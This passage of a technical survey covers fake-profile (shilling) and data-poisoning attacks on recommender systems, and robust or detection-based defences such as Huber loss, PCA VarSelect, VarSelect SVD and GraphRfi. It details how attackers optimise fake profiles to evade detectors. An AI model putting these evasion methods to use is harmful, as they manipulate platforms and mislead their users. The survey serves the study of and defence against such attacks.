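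The result is less reassuring for targeted attacks because it limits only the average error over the whole table of ratings. An attacker can promote one film out of thousands while barely changing that average, as Lam and Riedl's experiments showed.

### Giving less weight to surprising ratings

Ordinary matrix factorisation minimises squared errors, which makes it sensitive to extreme ratings. If $e_{u,i} = r_{u,i} - p_u^\top q_i$ is the error on one rating, the squared loss $e^2$ has the derivative $2e$, so a rating that is 3 stars away from the prediction pulls three times as hard on the model as one that is 1 star away. Statisticians have known how to limit this pull since the 1960s. An M-estimator replaces the square with another function $\rho(e)$, and Huber's version is

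$$\rho(e) = \begin{cases} e^2 & \text{if } |e| \le c \\ 2c|e| - c^2 & \text{if } |e| > c \end{cases}$$

The derivative is still $2e$ for small errors, but beyond $c$ it stays at $2c$ or $-2c$, which limits the influence of any single rating. The usual choice is $c = 1.345$, measured in units of the typical error, which is only about 5% less efficient than least squares when the errors are normally distributed.

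To apply this to factorisation, replace $e_{u,i}^2$ with $\rho(e_{u,i})$ in the training objective and hold the user vectors fixed. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $q_i$ is zero:

$$\sum_u \rho'(e_{u,i})\, p_u = 2\lambda q_i$$

Now write $\rho'(e)$ as $2\,w(e)\,e$, where the weight is $w(e) = \min(1,\, c/|e|)$. Substituting $r_{u,i} - p_u^\top q_i$ for $e_{u,i}$ and solving for $q_i$ gives

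$$q_i = \Big(\sum_u w_{u,i}\, p_u p_u^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \sum_u w_{u,i}\, r_{u,i}\, p_u$$

This is the ordinary formula with a weight on each rating. The weights depend on the errors and the errors depend on $q_i$, so training repeats a cycle in which it computes the errors, sets the weights and solves for the item vectors, then does the same for the user vectors. Ratings close to the prediction keep a weight of 1, while one that is 2.69 stars away gets a weight of 0.5.

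Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl (2007), in *Robust collaborative filtering*, built a matrix factorisation algorithm on M-estimators and studied its stability. They concluded that M-estimators "do not add significant stability to recommendation", but found that the algorithm could recommend better than existing ones. Both findings make sense if honest users' errors are scattered, so that a robust loss can average them out, while fake users all make the same error on purpose. Later surveys often list the algorithm simply as a robust method.

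A single film is enough to show the problem. This example leaves out the vectors and estimates only the film's typical rating, with a typical error of 1 star. The last column of the table uses least trimmed squares, another robust method, which here keeps the 30 ratings that fit best and discards the rest.

| Ratings of the film | Mean | Huber estimate | Least trimmed squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 genuine 2s and 5 fake 5s | 2.43 | 2.22 | 2.00 |
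| 5 genuine 2s and 30 fake 5s | 4.57 | 4.78 | 5.00 |

The Huber estimate halves the damage in the first row but increases it in the second. In the second row, the estimate starts at the mean, 4.57, which is 2.57 stars from the honest ratings and only 0.43 from the fake ones. The honest ratings therefore get a weight of 0.52 while the fake ones keep their full weight, and the estimate moves up to 4.76. This lowers the weight of the honest ratings a little more, and the estimate settles at 4.78, where the upward pull of the 30 fake users (0.22 each) balances the downward pull of the five honest users (1.345 each, the maximum).

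A robust loss favours the majority, and fake users can easily be the majority on an obscure film. In a full factorisation, each fake user also has their own vector, so training can reduce the error on a fake 5 by adjusting that vector as well as the film's. The fake rating then fits well and keeps a high weight, while an honest user with an unusual opinion may fit worse and lose influence.

Cheng and Hurley (2010), in *Robust Collaborative Recommendation by Least Trimmed Squares Matrix Factorization*, tried the more drastic remedy. Least trimmed squares sorts the squared errors from smallest to largest and minimises the sum of only the first $h$:

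$$\min_{p,q} \sum_{j=1}^{h} (e^2)_{(j)}$$

where $(e^2)_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th smallest squared error. The usual way to fit such a model is to train it, drop the ratings with the largest errors, retrain on the rest, and repeat, which allows a dropped rating to return if it later fits. The difference from Huber's method is that a rating far from the prediction has no influence at all, whereas under Huber's loss it still pulls with the maximum force. Thirty moderately weighted fake ratings can add up to a large pull, but thirty discarded ones add up to nothing.

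Cheng and Hurley reported that their method was more robust than both least squares and M-estimators, and more accurate than earlier robust recommenders. The second row of the table still applies to it. If the fake ratings fit the model better than the honest ones, trimming removes the honest ones. The operator must also choose $h$ without knowing how many ratings are fake, and setting it too low discards honest but unusual ratings.

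A later paper, *Scalable Robust Matrix Factorization with Nonconvex Loss* (2017), uses losses that level off as errors grow. Its method had the lowest error of those compared on three MovieLens datasets. The test simulated a love/hate attack by changing all existing ratings of 3% of the films to the minimum or maximum. Unlike profile injection, this added no fake users and left no honest ratings of those films. The test also measured overall error rather than prediction shift or hit ratio.

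*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) provides more direct evidence about attacks. A robust matrix-completion method called RDMC kept the average prediction shift close to zero under nuke attacks on MovieLens 100K, across ten data splits and with each of three loss functions. Two comparison methods, one of them a neural network, did not withstand the attacks. So the pessimistic conclusion of 2007 does not hold for every robust loss and every attack. A bounded loss can work well when honest ratings of the target outnumber the fake ones, as in the first row of the table, but a push attack on a film with five ratings remains a much harder case.

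### Finding suspects from the way users vary together

The 35 ratings in the second row of the table don't by themselves indicate which are fake, because it is not unusual for five people to dislike a film and thirty to love it. The evidence has to come from what else those thirty users did. Hand-made features use this evidence, but choosing them requires some idea of the attack. Mehta, Hofmann and Fankhauser (2007), in *Lies and propaganda*, and Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, looked for methods that needed neither labelled examples nor a long list of features.

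The more successful one, PCA VarSelect, uses principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the few directions along which a set of variables varies most, and people commonly use it to decide which variables they can drop without losing much information. PCA VarSelect treats each user as a variable and looks for the users it could drop most safely:

1. Standardise each user's ratings to have mean 0 and variance 1, and fill the gaps with zeros.
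2. Calculate the covariance between every pair of users, which gives a square matrix $S$ with one row and one column per user.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues. These are the principal components, and each has one entry per user, which is large in size if the user takes part in that pattern of variation.
4. Score each user by adding the squares of their entries in the first three components: $\mathrm{score}(u) = x_{1,u}^2 + x_{2,u}^2 + x_{3,u}^2$.
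5. Flag the $r$ users with the lowest scores.

The method therefore flags the users closest to the origin when the three components are used as coordinates. Shams and Leith implemented it this way as a baseline in 2023.

Genuine users score high because they watch many of the same popular films and broadly agree about which are good. A fake user with random fillers mostly rates films that few others have seen, so their covariance with other users is low. Suppose there are four genuine users with a covariance of 0.5 between each pair, and two fake users with a covariance of 0.2 with each other and 0.1 with each genuine user. All six have variance 1. In the first component, each genuine user's entry is 0.49 and each fake user's is 0.14, so the squares are 0.24 and 0.02.

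In the example, which has only six users, the second component belongs almost entirely to the two fake ones and would give them high scores. In real data, the leading components usually reflect genuine differences in taste, such as those between fans of horror and fans of romance. But a large enough group of fake users who closely resemble one another could in principle produce a component of its own and so escape detection.

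A second detector, based on PLSA, uses the segments described earlier. Fake users tend to end up in the same segment, which is unusually tight, so the detector measures how far each segment's members lie from its centre and removes the tightest segment. The operator can then adjust the remaining probabilities and rerun the last few steps of training, which largely preserves PLSA's accuracy and greatly reduces the prediction shift. However, if the detector picks the wrong segment, it removes an entire segment of genuine users. This happened about 20% of the time, which limited recall to 80%, and the fake users in weaker attacks tended to be spread over several segments.

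PCA VarSelect did very well against an average attack with an attack size of 10%, and against a mixture of random, average and bandwagon profiles. But in these tests Mehta set $r$ to the exact number of fake users, which is a considerable advantage. It removes the hardest decision an operator faces, which is whether there is an attack at all. It also makes precision and recall always equal, because each genuine user flagged by mistake leaves exactly one fake user unflagged.

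### Training without the suspects' ratings

An operator could simply delete the suspects. Mehta and Nejdl (2008), in *Attack resistant collaborative filtering*, instead built PCA VarSelect into the factorisation, in a method called VarSelect SVD. They started from an algorithm that learns one factor at a time and improves it after each rating. With a single factor, $p_u$ and $q_i$ are plain numbers, and each rating changes both by a small step of size $\eta$:

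$$p_u \leftarrow p_u + \eta\, e_{u,i}\, q_i \qquad\qquad q_i \leftarrow q_i + \eta\, e_{u,i}\, p_u$$

The second update is where an attack does its damage, because it lets a user's rating move the item. VarSelect SVD reduces the suspects' contribution to the model to zero. In the notation above, this amounts to multiplying the second update by $t_u$, which is 0 for suspects and 1 for everyone else:

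$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \eta\, t_u\, e_{u,i}\, p_u$$

After the first factor converges, the algorithm fits the next one to the remaining errors. The operator can still fit $p_u$ for a suspect, using item values learned from other people. A real customer whom the detector flagged by mistake then continues to get personal recommendations, but their ratings no longer affect what others see. This does much less harm than wrongly closing the account.

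For the film with five genuine 2s and 30 fake 5s, VarSelect SVD could return the estimate to 2, which no loss function could do. This would require PCA to flag all 30 fake users, leaving only the genuine ratings. If PCA misses five of them, its recall is still a respectable 83%, but the remaining ten ratings average 3.5. Protecting a rarely rated film therefore depends on catching nearly every fake user.

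Mehta and Nejdl also ran VarSelect SVD with a fixed 7% of all users treated as suspects, because a real operator would not know how many users were fake. If that guess is wrong, the method misclassifies some users even when every fake user scores lower than every genuine one. The best possible outcomes on MovieLens 100K are as follows.

| Attack size | Fake users | Suspects at 7% | Genuine users flagged | Fake users missed |
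|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| 1% | 9 | 67 | 58 | 0 |
| 5% | 47 | 69 | 22 | 0 |
| 10% | 94 | 73 | 0 | 21 |

Below an attack size of about 7%, the guess is safe but discards genuine ratings. Judging by Williams's results, losing the ratings of 66 genuine users probably has little effect on overall accuracy. But PCA flags the users who have least in common with the rest, and they may be most of the audience for a minority film, whose vector is then based on very little data. Above 7%, some fake users must go undetected, and the 21 in the last row outnumber the genuine raters of many films.

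Choosing $r$ remains a problem. Shams and Leith fixed it at 10% in their tests of PCA. One later variant is designed to work without $r$ by running PCA twice, before and after adding random noise to the ratings.

A method from 2020 uses the factorisation itself to identify suspicious users and items, trimming those that fit badly during training. It combines trimming with the observation that fake ratings come in profiles. With an attack size of 5% and fake users who rated 10% of the items, it detected 89% of random attackers and 79% of bandwagon attackers. In the same test, PCA detected none of the random attackers, far worse than its early results.

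### Attacks designed for the new models

All the good results for clustering and factorisation came from tests using attacks designed for nearest-neighbour recommenders. Cheng and Hurley (2009), in *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems*, argued that this was why the models looked robust, and that nobody had yet targeted their specific weaknesses.

K-means contains an attack by grouping similar fake users into one segment, so an attacker can weaken this defence by making them dissimilar. In the earlier example with 30 segments, suppose that the 60 fake users imitate 30 different kinds of people and two of them land in each segment. Each segment then has one genuine rating of 2 and two fake ratings of 5, which average 4. The film now looks good in all 30 segments instead of one, although the attacker uses the same number of accounts.

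Cheng and Hurley's high-diversity attack works on this principle. With an attack size of 5% on MovieLens, it increased the number of predictions of 4 stars or more by about 40%, compared with about 10% for a plain average attack of the same size. In a companion paper, Cheng and Hurley (2009) designed attacks on factor-analysis and k-means recommenders that again outperformed the traditional attacks.

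Diversity also helps attackers evade detectors, many of which assume that fake users resemble one another. The profiles in the high-diversity attack had low similarity to each other, and Cheng and Hurley found that it was easy to disguise them from PCA while keeping them effective. This is plausible given how PCA VarSelect scores users, since a fake user who follows the tastes of one genuine group shares that group's variation and need not lie near the origin. However, an attacker needs better information about the audience to imitate 30 kinds of people than to copy the average rating of each film.

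The Average-over-Popular attack is simpler. Hurley and colleagues (2009) found that PCA detection succeeded because of how the standard attacks choose and rate their fillers. Random and average attacks choose fillers evenly from the whole catalogue, which real people don't do. Average-over-Popular still rates each filler near its average but chooses fillers only from the most popular items. If 50 fillers come from the 168 most popular films in MovieLens 100K (the top 10%), and half of a typical user's ratings are for those films, the fake user and the typical user share about 16 films instead of the three expected with random fillers. This raises the fake user's covariance with real users, so PCA loses much of the difference it depends on.

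Hurley and colleagues then built a detector for their own attack. It models users as a mixture of normal distributions, with genuine and fake users following different ones, and estimates which distribution each user more probably came from. Both a version trained on labelled examples and one trained without labels could detect the attack. Detection is still possible because a genuine user's choices among popular films are correlated (someone who has seen one *Star Wars* film has usually seen another), while the attacker picks from those films at random.

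Another detector uses this difference directly. It sorts rating behaviour into several types and assumes that the fake type is the one whose choice of items has the highest entropy, meaning that it is spread most evenly. A third builds a table of the similarities between all pairs of users and searches for the block with the highest values. It outperformed UnRAP on MovieLens 100K and did well against Average-over-Popular profiles, but its design relies on fake users resembling one another, which the high-diversity attack avoids.

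Changing the recommender also offers some protection. O'Mahony and colleagues proposed giving more weight to unpopular shared items when choosing neighbours, reasoning that two people who love the same obscure film have more in common than two who like the same blockbuster. This left the average error unchanged and made attacks that rely on popular items much less effective. An attacker could switch to obscure filler items, but few users have rated those, and PCA handles such attacks best.

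PCA is still used as a first step that needs little computation. *SemanticShield* (2025) uses it to narrow down the users whom a language model will then examine. Unlike PCA VarSelect, it ignores distance from the origin and flags any user who lies very close to another user after the projection, which suits near-identical profiles. It separately flags users who rate an unusually large share of unpopular items, which suits profiles with random fillers. Diverse profiles built from popular items could pass both filters, and the system treats all users who pass as genuine without showing them to the language model.

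## What changed when attackers began to optimise their fake profiles?

In all the attacks described so far, researchers wrote the rule for generating fake profiles by hand. Each rule leaves a regularity that a defender can look for, such as filler ratings close to each film's average or fillers spread evenly over the catalogue. From 2016, researchers began to use algorithms to search for the profiles that would do the most damage to a particular recommender. These profiles depend on the dataset, the recommender and the target item, so a defender has no fixed pattern to learn in advance. The search can also penalise profiles that look unusual, so once a detection feature is published, an attacker can optimise profiles to evade it.

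### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The recommender trains on the fake data along with everything else, so the attacker has to predict how training will respond. Let $D$ be the genuine data, $F$ the fake profiles, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ its training loss. The attacker's problem is

$$\max_{F \in \mathcal{F}} A(\theta^*(F)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(F) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, D \cup F)$$

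The condition on the right is ordinary training by an operator who doesn't know that $F$ is fake. On the left, the attacker picks the $F$ whose trained model scores highest on an attack objective $A$, such as the target item's hit ratio. The set $\mathcal{F}$ contains every $F$ within the attacker's limits, for example up to 50 fake users with up to 20 filler items each. Random, average and bandwagon profiles of that size all belong to $\mathcal{F}$, so an attacker who solved the problem exactly would do at least as well as with any of these templates.

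Nobody can solve this optimisation problem exactly at a realistic size. Ratings are whole numbers, the hit ratio jumps whenever the target item enters or leaves someone's list, and testing a single candidate set of fake profiles $F$ means training the recommender again. Attackers therefore approximate by allowing fractional ratings during the search and replacing the hit ratio with a smooth function that improves as the target's score approaches those of the items already on people's lists. They also work on a surrogate model, their own imitation of the recommender.

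Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, worked out how a trained factorisation model changes when a fake rating changes. The earlier formula for $q_i$ shows the main idea. If we hold the user vectors fixed, fake user $v$'s rating appears only in the second sum, where it multiplies $p_v$, so

$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial r_{v,i}} = \Big(\sum_u p_u p_u^\top + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} p_v$$

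Suppose there is one factor, every user's value for that factor is 1, and $\lambda = 1$. If five genuine users and one fake user have rated a film, each extra star from the fake user raises everyone's predicted rating by 1/7, or about 0.14. With 500 genuine ratings, each extra star raises it by only about 0.002. An attacker who can calculate these effects can improve the fake profiles step by step instead of guessing.

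Li and colleagues considered attackers with three kinds of goal: spoiling every prediction, shifting the predictions for one item, and a mixture of the two. One mixture rewards the attacker for promoting an item and penalises changing other predictions, so an operator who monitors overall accuracy would notice little change.

Their basic attack was effective but easy to spot, because its fake users chose which films to rate at random. A t-test comparing those choices with genuine users' choices found a significant difference ($p < 0.05$). A second version draws profiles at random but favours those with a high value of

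$$\beta A - \sum_{v,i} \frac{(r_{v,i} - \bar r_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of item $i$'s ratings. A small $\beta$ keeps the profiles close to typical ratings, and a large one puts the damage first. With $\beta = 0.6$, the p-value rose to about 0.7 and the attack lost only a little of its effect. Passing one test of item choice is weak evidence that a profile is hard to detect, but the formula makes the trade-off between damage and disguise explicit.

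### What happened when a detector was in place

*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) applied the two-level problem to a recommender that links users to the items they have rated. The recommender takes a random walk along these links, starting at a user and repeatedly jumping back to that user, and recommends the items it visits most often. On the Amazon Instant Video dataset (5,073 users), an optimised attack with an attack size of 1% raised the hit ratio of randomly chosen targets from 0.2% to 6.3%, compared with 4.0% for an average attack.

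The team then trained a classifier on RDMA and similar features, using examples of each attack. It missed 22% of the optimised fake users and 29% of those from the average attack, so the optimised profiles were slightly easier to catch. After the flagged users were removed, the optimised attack still had a hit ratio of 2.0%, against 1.0% for the average attack, mainly because each remaining fake user did more damage.

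Two later experiments on other kinds of recommender also measured attacks with and without a detector. In *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) attacked matrix factorisation. They estimated which 400 genuine users had the most influence on predictions for the target, and optimised the attack for only those users. This usually worked slightly better than optimising for everyone.

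Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attacked a neural network that combines matrix factorisation with several nonlinear layers. Because retraining such a network thousands of times would take too long, they trained a surrogate model to behave like a recommender that had already been poisoned successfully, and used its predictions to choose each fake user's filler items.

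The table gives the hit ratio for top-ten lists, averaged over ten randomly chosen target items. The attackers knew the recommender and all its data.

| Recommender and data | Attack size | Before attack | After attack | After attack, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation, Yelp | 0.5% (58 fake users) | 0.15% | 22.6% | 4.7% |
| Factorisation, Yelp | 1% (115) | 0.15% | 44.2% | 18.3% |
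| Factorisation, Yelp | 5% (577) | 0.15% | 68.1% | 45.0% |
| Neural network, MovieLens 100K | 1% (9) | 0.25% | 0.46% | 0.29% |
| Neural network, MovieLens 100K | 3% (28) | 0.25% | 1.00% | 0.45% |
| Neural network, MovieLens 100K | 5% (47) | 0.25% | 1.51% | 0.67% |

The fake users had a much larger effect on Yelp than on MovieLens. On Yelp, 58 fake users put the target in front of about 2,600 people, while on MovieLens, 47 raised the target's audience from about two people to 14. The recommenders are different, but the data probably matter too. The average item has 20 ratings in the Yelp data and 59 in MovieLens 100K, so 58 fake ratings easily outnumber the real ones for an average item on Yelp.

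Both detectors were support vector machines, and both had examples of the attack they faced, which a real operator would probably not have. On Yelp, at an attack size of 0.5%, the detector cut the hit ratio of the basic attack from 2016 from 16.2% to 0.6%, while the newer attack kept about a fifth of its effect. At 5%, the detector made less difference, and the 2016 attack still reached a hit ratio of 41%.

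Huang and colleagues added a second step to their detector. This step looks for items with suspiciously many top ratings and clears any suspect who did not give at least one of them a top rating. Against random and bandwagon attacks with an attack size of 5%, the detector missed at most about 1% of the fake users and flagged almost no genuine ones. Against the optimised attack, it missed 23% of the fake users (11 of 47) and wrongly flagged 13% of genuine users (about 122 people). At attack sizes of 1% or less, the optimised attack did no better than the template attacks once the detector was in place.

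All three of these attacks optimise only which items a fake user rates. They draw the filler ratings from a normal distribution around each item's average, as an average attack does. A feature like filler variance is calculated from the ratings and captures little about the choice of items, which is the part of the attack that has improved.

Fake users did not even need to rate the target item. When Huang and colleagues dropped that requirement, an attack size of 5% still raised the target's hit ratio from 0.25% to 0.64%, while the template attacks had almost no effect. They suggested this as a way to evade detectors that search for a shared target.

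### Learning to imitate real users

Another group of attacks uses models trained to imitate genuine profiles. *Adversarial Recommendation* (Christakopoulou and Banerjee, 2018) used a generative adversarial network, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator produces fake profiles, and the discriminator classifies profiles as real or fake. Both improve during training until, ideally, the discriminator does no better than chance.

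A realistic profile does not by itself advance the attacker's goal, so a second stage adjusts the generated profiles to do so. The attacker changes them slightly, retrains a copy of the recommender, checks whether this helped, and repeats. A further step keeps the ratings within a realistic range. To check realism, Christakopoulou and Banerjee compared the largest eigenvalues of the item correlations in real and fake data. These eigenvalues summarise the same kind of joint variation that PCA detectors use.

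*Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced AUSH, which builds fake profiles from real ones instead of random noise. It copies some of a genuine user's ratings as filler, and a generator adds ratings for the selected items. This preserves the correlations between a real person's choices. The Average-over-Popular attack lacked these correlations, which made it detectable. AUSH's fake users can also have a taste for niche items, unlike those in random and average attacks.

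Lin and colleagues described AUSH as "virtually undetectable" by the best existing detector, but that result covers only one detector. Because AUSH copies from real profiles, a defender could search for accounts whose ratings overlap unusually closely with someone else's. The same group's later system, Leg-UP (*Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles*, 2022), also starts from real profiles and is designed for attackers who don't know how the recommender works.

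### How realistic are the attacker's budget and knowledge?

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker knows a great deal. Li and colleagues defended this as a worst-case test, arguing that security should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. Huang and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can use a crawler to collect public ratings from Amazon and Yelp. However, many services train on clicks and viewing times, which are not public.

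An attack can remain almost as effective when the attacker has only some of the data. Huang and colleagues' attack reached a hit ratio of 0.92% using only 30% of the ratings in MovieLens 1M, a set of about a million ratings, compared with 0.99% using all of them and 0.69% for a random attack.

Choosing the wrong kind of surrogate can matter more. In 2018, Fang and colleagues optimised profiles for the random-walk recommender and used them against matrix factorisation. With an attack size of 1% on the Amazon data, these profiles reached a hit ratio of 41.6%, only 0.2 percentage points above random profiles. Huang and colleagues kept most of their advantage when they changed only the number of layers in the target network, a much smaller mismatch.

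Attackers also need enough accounts. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) observed in *IndirectAD* that sceptics dismiss poisoning because attackers typically need to control at least 1% of a platform's users. That figure is not a strict minimum. The optimised attack on Yelp reached a hit ratio of 6.4% with an attack size of 0.3%, although its designers assumed full knowledge.

IndirectAD is designed to relax both assumptions. Directly promoting an item that has little appeal to its intended audience takes many fake accounts. The attacker instead finds a "trigger" item that is easier to promote to those people, and has fake users interact with both the trigger and the target item. The recommender learns to associate the two, so when the trigger rises in the recommendations, the target rises too. Mao and colleagues computed the fake profiles from half of the data, using a matrix factorisation surrogate.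 They then tested the profiles on recommenders trained on all of the data, including two neural networks that the attacker had not modelled.

On Amazon Books, IndirectAD used ten fake users (0.1% of the users in the attacker's half) to get the target into the top-20 lists of 1.14% of a group with similar tastes, up from zero. With five fake users, the share was 0.38%. An earlier injection attack left the share at zero in both cases. When the audience was a random third of all users, IndirectAD's results fell to 0.40% with ten fake users and 0.01% with five.

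The results on MovieLens 1M are less convincing. A single fake user appeared to raise one recommender's hit ratio from 5.8% to 6.2%, but two runs without an attack differed by at least as much, at 5.4% and 5.8%.

The link between trigger and target can also make the attack easier to detect. Mao and colleagues built a simple detector that scores users by how often their items occur together in the data. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random fake user as more suspicious than a random genuine one (0.5 is chance). When every fake user had both items, the AUC was 0.72 and the hit ratio was 0.74%. When only 30% had both, the AUC fell to 0.61, but the hit ratio fell too, to 0.40%, not far above the earlier attack's 0.31%.

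A published graph-based detector scored at most 0.22, which is worse than chance. This does not prove that the attack is hidden, because a defender could reverse the detector's ranking and score at least 0.78.

On a service with ten million users, even 0.05% is 5,000 accounts. Mao and colleagues acknowledged that a real platform would also check registrations, timing and bot-like behaviour. However, percentages may overstate how many fake accounts an attacker needs to target an obscure item, since a new book can have very few ratings on a site of any size.

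### What defences now had to do

A detector trained on known attacks offers little assurance against an attacker who can compute a new one. Later defences needed to find fake users without examples of the attack, and to consider which items a user chooses as well as how they rate them. One way is to let a model learn a representation of each user from the data, instead of listing features by hand. But an attacker who knows the model can add its suspicion score as another penalty when optimising fake profiles, just as Li and colleagues penalised unusual ratings.

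Robust training faces the same problem. Li and colleagues suggested combining models trained on different samples of the data, which would dilute the effect of the fake profiles. The operator could also simulate an attacker during training and teach the recommender to withstand the simulated attacks. That protects against those attacks and perhaps similar ones, but the simulation, like the real attacker, only approximates a solution to the two-level problem of choosing the profiles that best serve the attacker's goal once the recommender has trained on them.

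Any particular attack shows that the worst possible damage is at least as large as the damage it causes. To know that the damage can be no larger than some limit $B$, a defender needs a proof that

$$A(\theta^*(F)) \le B \quad \text{for every } F \in \mathcal{F}$$

Such a guarantee covers fake profiles however the attacker finds them, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Huang and colleagues noted in 2021 that guarantees against poisoning already existed for classifiers, which output a single label, but had not yet been extended to recommenders, which output a list of $K$ items.

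## Can a recommender learn which users to distrust while it trains?

From 2020, researchers tried building the detector into the recommender, so that one model would learn both what users like and how much to trust each of them. VarSelect SVD had already ignored suspected attackers during training, but it gave each user a fixed weight of 0 or 1. In the newer methods, the weight can take any value between 0 and 1 and changes during training. Most of these methods represent the data as a graph.

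### Passing messages between users and items

We can turn a rating table into a graph by making each user and each item a node and drawing an edge between a user and every item they have rated or clicked on. A graph convolutional network gives each node a vector, as matrix factorisation does, and then updates the vectors in rounds. In each round, every node collects its neighbours' vectors (the "messages") and combines them into its new vector. After one round, Alice's vector reflects the films she has watched, and after two, it reflects the other people who watched those films.

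The common simple form is LightGCN. Earlier graph recommenders passed every message through learned matrices and nonlinear functions, a design that came from networks for classifying nodes with rich descriptions, such as academic papers with titles and abstracts. A user or item in collaborative filtering has only an ID number. He, Li and colleagues (2020), in *LightGCN*, found that removing both steps made recommendations more accurate, and their stripped-down model beat the leading graph recommender of the time by about 16% on average. Its whole update rule is

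$$e_u^{(k+1)} = \sum_{i \in N_u} \frac{e_i^{(k)}}{\sqrt{|N_u|\,|N_i|}} \qquad\qquad e_i^{(k+1)} = \sum_{u \in N_i} \frac{e_u^{(k)}}{\sqrt{|N_i|\,|N_u|}}$$

Here $e^{(k)}$ is a node's vector after $k$ rounds, $N_u$ is the set of items user $u$ interacted with, and $N_i$ is the set of users who interacted with item $i$. The square roots stop the vectors from growing with every round. They also weaken messages from popular nodes, so a message from a film with 400 viewers is one-tenth as strong as one from a film with four. A node's final vector is usually the plain average of its starting vector and its vector from each round. The predicted score is the dot product of the user's and the item's final vectors, and training adjusts only the starting vectors.

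Suppose Alice has watched *Alien* and *Jaws*, and an attacker wants to show her a target film that nobody has watched. One fake user clicks on *Alien* and the target, and another on *Jaws* and the target. Every node now has two neighbours, so each round replaces a node's value with the average of its neighbours' values. To keep the arithmetic short, each vector below is a single number that stands for horror.

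| Node | Neighbours | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | *Alien*, *Jaws* | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| *Alien* | Alice, Fake 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| *Jaws* | Alice, Fake 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fake 1 | *Alien*, target | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fake 2 | *Jaws*, target | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Target | Fake 1, Fake 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

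The target's score with Alice rises from 0 to 0.14 (0.83 × 0.17) before any training, although no real person has watched it. In matrix factorisation, the score would stay at 0 until training changed it. *Anti-FakeU* (2023) attributes graph recommenders' greater vulnerability to this mechanism, because each round of aggregation carries the effect of a false edge further from the fake user.

Defenders adopted the same mechanism. Fake 1 and Fake 2 have nothing in common except the target, so a detector that examines one profile at a time would miss the connection. In the graph they are two steps apart, so after two rounds each one's vector contains part of the other's. As He and colleagues note, the second round makes the vectors of users who share items more similar. Accounts that work together share at least a target and often some fillers, so a classifier that takes these vectors as input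 can judge each account partly by the others in its group.

### GraphRfi: one model for recommending and detecting

*GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) addresses two weaknesses of detecting fraudsters before training the recommender. Detectors tuned for high recall remove some genuine users by mistake, and the recommender can't correct the error once a user is gone. Detection also happens before the recommender has learned anything. RDMA, for example, penalises someone who hates blockbusters and loves obscure horror, although a trained recommender may predict that person's ratings very well.

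GraphRfi has a graph network that predicts ratings and a classifier that estimates whether each user is a fraudster. Each supplies information to the other.

The graph network does not start from a blank slate. A user's starting vector is a list of hand-made features, including the share of ratings at each star level, the time between first and last rating, the length of the username, the sentiment of the reviews and the votes other people gave them. Items start with random vectors. The message from an item to a user combines the item's vector with a learned vector for the star rating, so that a 5 and a 1 for the same film send different messages. The user's new vector is

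$$z_u = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W \sum_{k} \alpha_{u,k}\, h_k + b\Big)$$

where $h_k$ is the message from neighbour $k$ (the user's own old vector also counts as a neighbour), $W$ and $b$ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The attention weights $\alpha_{u,k}$ add up to 1, and a small neural network sets them, so some items can matter more than others. Items collect messages from users in the same way. A further network takes the user's and the item's vectors and predicts the rating. GraphRfi uses only direct connections between users and items, which means that it captures links between accomplices less directly than a two-round model would.

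The classifier receives the user's vector $z_u$ and one more number, the mean squared error of the recommender's predictions for that user:

$$\mathrm{error}_u = \frac{1}{|N_u|}\sum_{i \in N_u} (r_{u,i} - \hat r_{u,i})^2$$

Zhang and colleagues assumed that genuine users are fairly consistent, so a user whose ratings remain hard to predict is more likely to be a fraudster.

The classifier is a neural random forest of five decision trees, each three levels deep. At every branch, an ordinary decision tree sends each user either left or right. A tiny change in the input usually leaves the tree's output unchanged but occasionally makes it jump, so gradient-based training can't improve such a tree. A neural tree instead sends the user left with some probability and right with the rest. For example, if a tree's only branch sends a user left with probability 0.8, and the left leaf gives a 90% chance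 of fraud and the right leaf 10%, the tree's estimate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The forest averages its trees' estimates. Every part of the calculation has a gradient, so the forest and the graph network can train together.

They do so by minimising a joint loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,i)\in E} P_u\,(r_{u,i}-\hat r_{u,i})^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} -\ln P(y_u)$$

$E$ is the set of ratings, $U$ the set of users, $P_u$ the estimated probability that user $u$ is genuine, and $P(y_u)$ the probability the forest gives the user's known label. The first sum is the usual squared error, with each user's ratings weighted by $P_u$. If the forest gives a user a 90% chance of being fraudulent, a rating 3 stars away from the prediction adds 0.9 to the sum instead of 9. The second sum trains the forest on the labels, and $\lambda$ sets its importance. Without the labels, the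 model could reduce its loss by assigning a low $P_u$ to every user whose ratings are hard to predict.

### How well GraphRfi worked

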